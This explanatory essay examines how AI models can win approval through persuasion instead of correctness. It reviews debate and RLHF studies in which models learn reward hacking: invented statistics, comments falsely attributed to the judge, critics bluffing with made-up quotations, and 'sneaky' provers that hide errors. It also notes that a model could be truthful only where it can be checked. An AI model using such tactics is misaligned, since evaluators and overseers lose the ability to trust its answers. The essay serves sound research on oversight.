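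### What approval teaches a speaker

Suppose an AI model answers questions and earns a point whenever a judge accepts its answer. It is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Overall, the judge accepts

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

If the model becomes right 10 points more often, the share of its answers that the judge accepts rises by only 3 points, because the judge accepts right answers 30 points more often than wrong ones. That 30-point gap is truth's persuasive advantage, and the smaller it is, the less the model is rewarded for becoming more accurate. If the model instead learns a confident tone that makes the judge accept 10 points more of all its answers, right and wrong, the share rises by 10 points. Even a trick that raised acceptance by 10 points for wrong answers alone would raise the share by 4 points.

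What the model learns also depends on how hard each improvement is to learn. Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score, so if a confident tone is easier to learn than better reasoning, the model learns the tone, even if it has no intention to deceive. Greater accuracy may then raise its score even less than before. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, being right 10 percentage points more often raises the model's acceptance rate by only 1 point. Judge exploitation means winning through a judge's systematic errors rather than the merits of the case. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking.

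### Styles that sway human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway people who hear both sides. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. Two AI speakers accused different suspects, one of whom was the real culprit. Both speakers knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts.

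In most debates, one speaker used a style aimed at a known bias. Some speakers built on the first information the judge had heard, and others argued at greater length or used logical fallacies or technical jargon. The opponent's words were the same as in a plain version of the debate. These styles moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the speaker who used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

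The researchers gave each style to the true side as often as to the false one. If judges would be right 60% of the time after a plain debate, an 8.6-point shift would make them right about 69% of the time when the true side used the style and 51% when the false side did. The 8.6 points are an average over both sides, so they don't show whether such styles help false accusations more than true ones.

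The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The researchers had screened the manipulated debates with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one of these judges towards the speaker using the style and none away, and otherwise generated a new version. The result therefore reflects debates selected for their effect on AI judges, rather than the effect of jargon or length in general. It may be a better guide to what training would do, since training also favours versions that move a judge.

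The 88 people who correctly identified the biased speaker chose that speaker 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified the speaker after giving their verdict, so some may have called a speaker biased because they had already rejected the accusation.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong, so they were right only 41% of the time when the true side spoke second. Taken at face value, these figures give the true side an advantage of only 4 points, but the puzzles were hard because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect most readers thought was guilty.

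The effect of speaking order is uncertain because there were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If the second pair was harder, accuracy would have been lower there even if order had no effect. Differences between the stories could also explain why people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and others 46%. Looking at physical evidence may have helped, or some stories may have had more telling clues. Earlier results on the direction of the order effect are also mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, small AI judges often favoured the first argument, while the judge in the 2025 debates usually favoured whoever spoke second.

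Liu and colleagues told their speakers which style to use, so their experiment cannot show whether training models to win would teach them such styles.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The researchers used programming problems and questions about stories. For the programming problems, they replaced the human ratings with two simple tests that a program had to pass.

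People then evaluated the models' answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, which they could consult, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of the answers. When a model got a problem wrong both before and after training, evaluators were far more likely to accept the wrong answer it gave after training.

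| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | A model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

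Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

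Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found a simpler explanation for much of this. In the story task, the model that supplied the reward was not given the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. Accuracy therefore added almost nothing to the reward. The model in training could seldom have become more accurate anyway, because it was given only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

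Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table, but gave both models the full story, used a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, so the reward hacking had disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories short again, though accuracy then stayed close to chance.

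They did not repeat the other two training set-ups or the evaluation by people. The programming task had a similar but smaller flaw, because about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. The original researchers replied that they had meant the reward models to be flawed, like people who have no time to read the whole text. That is a reasonable way to represent some judges, and people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment mainly shows what training does when the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and is much weaker evidence about human feedback in general.

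In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied AI models that judge answers and train on their own verdicts. This method assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown depends on whether the answer is correct. Zhou argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons.

### Adding a critic

A judge who accepts too many wrong answers might do better if an opposing debater points out the mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered questions about stories more accurately after the debaters had been trained to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers.

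In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more direct test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the training feedback instead of people.) One model, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is right. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, objects to her solution before the judge votes, and his reward is the share of votes against her. The same model plays Alice and Bob, and the judge is not trained.

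Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge in this section's opening example would score about 0.32, close to truth's 30-point advantage.

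Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap, but that is only about 2 percentage points, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain this difference is. The steadier accuracy matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and may keep training a model that is getting worse.

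The experiment also suggests why persuading a judge can be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the models' skill at winning the judge's votes carried over to new problems better than their skill at finding correct answers. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, so a trick that works on one can work on others, whereas each problem calls for its own mathematics.

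The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. Alice learned to exploit this judge very quickly when there was no critic. Adding a critic helped, but the weakened judge still held up much less well than the stronger one had. Bob often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. An extra reply had made no difference with the stronger judge in preliminary tests.

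Other changes to the training did not work as well as debate. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Dividing her solution into short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected arguments instead of training the models, found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that improving the critic added little. It is therefore still unclear how much training a critic needs.

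### Critics who win with bad objections

The good results with Bob depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. According to the team's blog post, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

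Bob also has the advantage of replying second. He can read Alice's solution and pick the objection most likely to work, so her solution has to withstand every possible objection.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained AI models in a similar game and got a less encouraging result. Their proposer gave more correct answers as training went on, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

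| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough that the model still had much to learn | Mostly within the model's ability from the start |
| Limit on criticisms | 50 to 150 words | Several hundred words |
| Last speaker | Critic, except when Alice could reply | Critic |
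| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Mostly maintained | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise how hard the problems are. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic can find a real mistake in only 5% of solutions and has to win the rest with bad objections. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, the critic has real mistakes to expose in 30% of solutions. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. But the main version of Kenton's game had both of these features, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

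The length limit probably explains only part of the difference, since Kenton's critic also exploited the judge when there was no limit. The judges also differed, although Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour develop with a stronger judge, but more slowly. They report one run of each version, so chance may also have contributed. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to separate these explanations.

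The proposer can become more accurate even when the judge rejects most correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most answers, but a right answer is 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted, so the proposer still gains from being right. For this reason, the Google DeepMind researchers are willing to let Bob lie. After training, they use only Alice's first answer, and they compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The same judge would be useless in a court, or anywhere else that relies on the verdict itself, because it rejects 80% of right answers.

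### When an opponent protects truth

An opponent helps truth if sound objections persuade the judge sufficiently more often than unsound ones. Without a critic, the judge in the earlier example accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If a critic objects to every answer, and sound objections make the judge reject 60% of the wrong answers that would otherwise have been accepted, the judge accepts only 20% of wrong answers. If unsound objections make the judge reject 10% of the right answers that would otherwise have been accepted, the judge accepts 72% of right answers. Truth's advantage grows from 30 percentage points to 52.

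If unsound objections persuade the judge as often as sound ones, the judge accepts only 32% of right answers, and truth's advantage falls to 12 points. The judge would have done better without a critic. In this example, the critic helps only if unsound objections succeed less than 37.5% of the time. A more skilled critic may therefore help either truth or falsehood. Getting better at finding real errors makes the critic's sound objections more persuasive, but learning that the judge likes long, emphatic criticism makes its unsound ones more persuasive too.

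Truthful critics can also struggle to persuade. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with the correct answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway.

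Instructions to be honest made little difference in the long run. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, since he earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Incentives could also make a speaker more honest. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more votes.

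A judge who checks objections is harder to exploit in this way. Elasky and colleagues found that criticism helped when the judge treated it as a claim to verify. In mathematics, a judge can often verify an objection by repeating one step of the calculation, so a false accusation of an arithmetic error should fail if the judge can do the arithmetic. The judge in Kenton's experiment had a harder task because it had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have had to solve the whole problem to find out.

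Because these mathematics problems have known answers, the researchers could tell whether rising rewards came from better solutions or better persuasion. Debate training is intended for work without known answers, such as open-ended research and questions of judgement. There, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one. The Google DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. This would reveal when speakers exploit mistakes that only the weaker judge makes, but not when they exploit mistakes that both judges make.

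## What listeners do with arguments they cannot check

A judge who knows that speakers have learned to exploit judges' mistakes can ignore arguments altogether, assess the speaker instead, or demand arguments in a form that another person or a computer can check.

### Refusing to be moved

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He also read other fringe historians, and several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. He concluded from this that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

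If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, Alexander says, its convincingness is no evidence either way. The same reasoning applies, a little less strictly, when true conclusions have a small edge. Suppose 5% of the surprising claims a listener hears are true, and speakers can find an argument as good as this one for 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are true, and 45 of those come with such an argument. So do 760 of the 950 false ones. The chance that a claim with such an argument is true is therefore

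45 ÷ (45 + 760) ≈ 5.6%.

The listener's belief should hardly change, even if the argument feels like a proof. To raise the chance that the claim is true to 50%, such arguments would have to exist for fewer than 5% of false claims. A missing argument is slightly more informative here, because only 5 true claims and 190 false ones lack one, so the chance falls to 2.6%. Once speakers can argue equally well for anything, their arguments are as uninformative as what the used-car seller says, and truth has no persuasive advantage with listeners who know this.

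Listeners who don't know how often false claims have convincing arguments are more easily misled. If they believe that only 10% of false claims have one, they will put the chance that the claim is true at 32% instead of 5.6%. Alexander's example of the fringe historians suggests that listeners can correct that belief without finding a flaw in any argument. When five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four of the arguments support a false conclusion.

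The listener who rejects all 1,000 claims is right 95% of the time but has rejected all 50 true ones. This policy protects whatever the listener happened to believe first, and Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He thinks people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He uses this defence only against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and even there he needs some reason to trust the professors more than the fringe.

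### Judging the speaker

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and how often they have been right before.

A layperson who can't judge the experts' premises may still notice that one of them answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks the layperson can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. He is warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. AI has made even answering every objection a weaker sign, because a model can produce some answer to each one within seconds. An unanswered objection now mostly means that a human speaker ran out of time.

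Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement raises the chance that the claim is true to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the chance rises to 94%. If he believes whatever she believes, it stays at 80%, however many others do the same. Goldman shows that the second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. A critical colleague who accepts 90% of her true claims and 60% of her false ones would raise the chance to 86%.

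A speaker can make a claim look widely accepted by recruiting followers or running many copies of one AI model, and a layperson may struggle to tell these from independent experts. Credentials are harder to fake by talking well, but Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered what those institutions accept. If a whole discipline shares a bias, its credentials will reflect that bias.

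A speaker's interests are often easier to find out about, though speakers can hide them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs, the non-profit reports were all correct, and the companies' few unfavourable reports were deserved. Then a company report without an unfavourable conclusion lowers the chance that the drug deserves one only from 38% to about 35%. The companies may have tested better drugs, in which case such a report is stronger evidence that the drug is good.

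Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. For example, few people today can judge a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and check. Laypeople can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked without knowing why. A short record of success can be due to luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Someone who is guessing is much less likely to pick the right medicine out of tens of thousands for patient after patient.

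Speakers can still choose which successes to mention, so somebody else has to keep the record. A more serious problem is that a speaker can tell the truth when listeners will be able to check and lie when they won't. If Claude had known which answers the quiz takers could recognise, it could have earned their trust on those questions and used that trust to mislead them on the others. A good record on checkable questions is evidence about uncheckable ones only if the speaker can't tell the two kinds apart or doesn't want to exploit the difference.

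### Whether people are hard to mislead

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are good at evaluating what they are told. They compare a message with what they know, weigh the reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a motive to deceive. Mercier argues that when people are distracted or know too little to judge a message, they usually keep their existing opinion rather than accept the new claim.

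Mercier draws on research showing that mass persuasion often fails. Nazi radio broadcasts, for example, increased antisemitism where it already had a long history, and seem to have backfired where it did not. He also notes that when groups work on logic puzzles, one member with the right answer can usually convince the rest, but these listeners can check the arguments once they hear them. Pfänder and Altay found scepticism towards news, which also fits his view.

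The main objection is that people can be hard to persuade without being good at telling truth from falsehood. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian made a version of it in 2013, in reply to a paper by Dan Sperber, Mercier and others. He argued that listeners are poor at detecting lies but can mostly rely on what they hear because most speakers are honest. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. Mercier can answer that people in these experiments mostly have to judge by a stranger's manner, while in ordinary life they judge by background knowledge and the speaker's motives.

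If Michaelian is right, much of the advantage that truth seems to have in daily life comes from the speakers, and it should shrink when an experimenter assigns them a side. It did shrink when GPT-4o argued about conspiracy theories and was free to lie. Those participants had been chosen because they were unsure, so they had less reason to show the stubbornness that Mercier describes. Mercier could also point out that the effect of AI conversations about politics had mostly faded within months. But listeners who return to their old opinions also lose what they learned from honest speakers.

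### Training speakers to be checkable

A listener who can demand a clearer argument has less need to trust the speaker. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train AI models to write solutions to primary-school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

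The researchers had reason to worry about clarity. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions. With the new method, the helpful prover became more accurate over the training rounds and the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments.

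People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training made correct solutions easier to accept and incorrect ones harder to catch, so overall it could either increase or reduce truth's advantage. The method helps people if they receive only the helpful prover's work, so they must already know which role the model is playing.

Training the helpful prover to be clear also left it less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar loss when Alice had to write in short numbered steps. At least with current training methods, requiring a checkable argument can lead to a worse answer.

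### Results with and without a machine-checked proof

By 2026 AI models could also write proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language mentioned earlier. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

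For the other 58%, mathematicians had to read the proofs or fall back on the responses described above. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and that it revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting them would follow Alexander's policy, but it could also mean discarding a correct theorem.

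A reader who can't follow a proof can ask another AI model about it, but if the models disagree, the reader still has to decide which one to believe. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination".

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unchecked proofs, for the same reason that they need to know how often false claims come with good arguments. If the model had produced a wrong but convincing proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not really solve, that would add about 36 false results, nearly a tenth of the 372 families.

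On 26 October, OpenAI gave outsiders even less to check when it said its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until it decides, outsiders can judge only OpenAI, the committee and their records.

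When a company publishes a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust its account of the reasoning. If the checker works and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the checker will not accept a proof of a false formal statement, however skilled the speaker is. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, explains that readers still have to look for unfinished steps and added axioms. They also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so the checker will accept a proof that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but someone who knows the subject has to do it.

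The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In September OpenAI published a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). One lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can rely on the code for the answer, but no machine has checked the argument they would read in the paper to learn why it is true.
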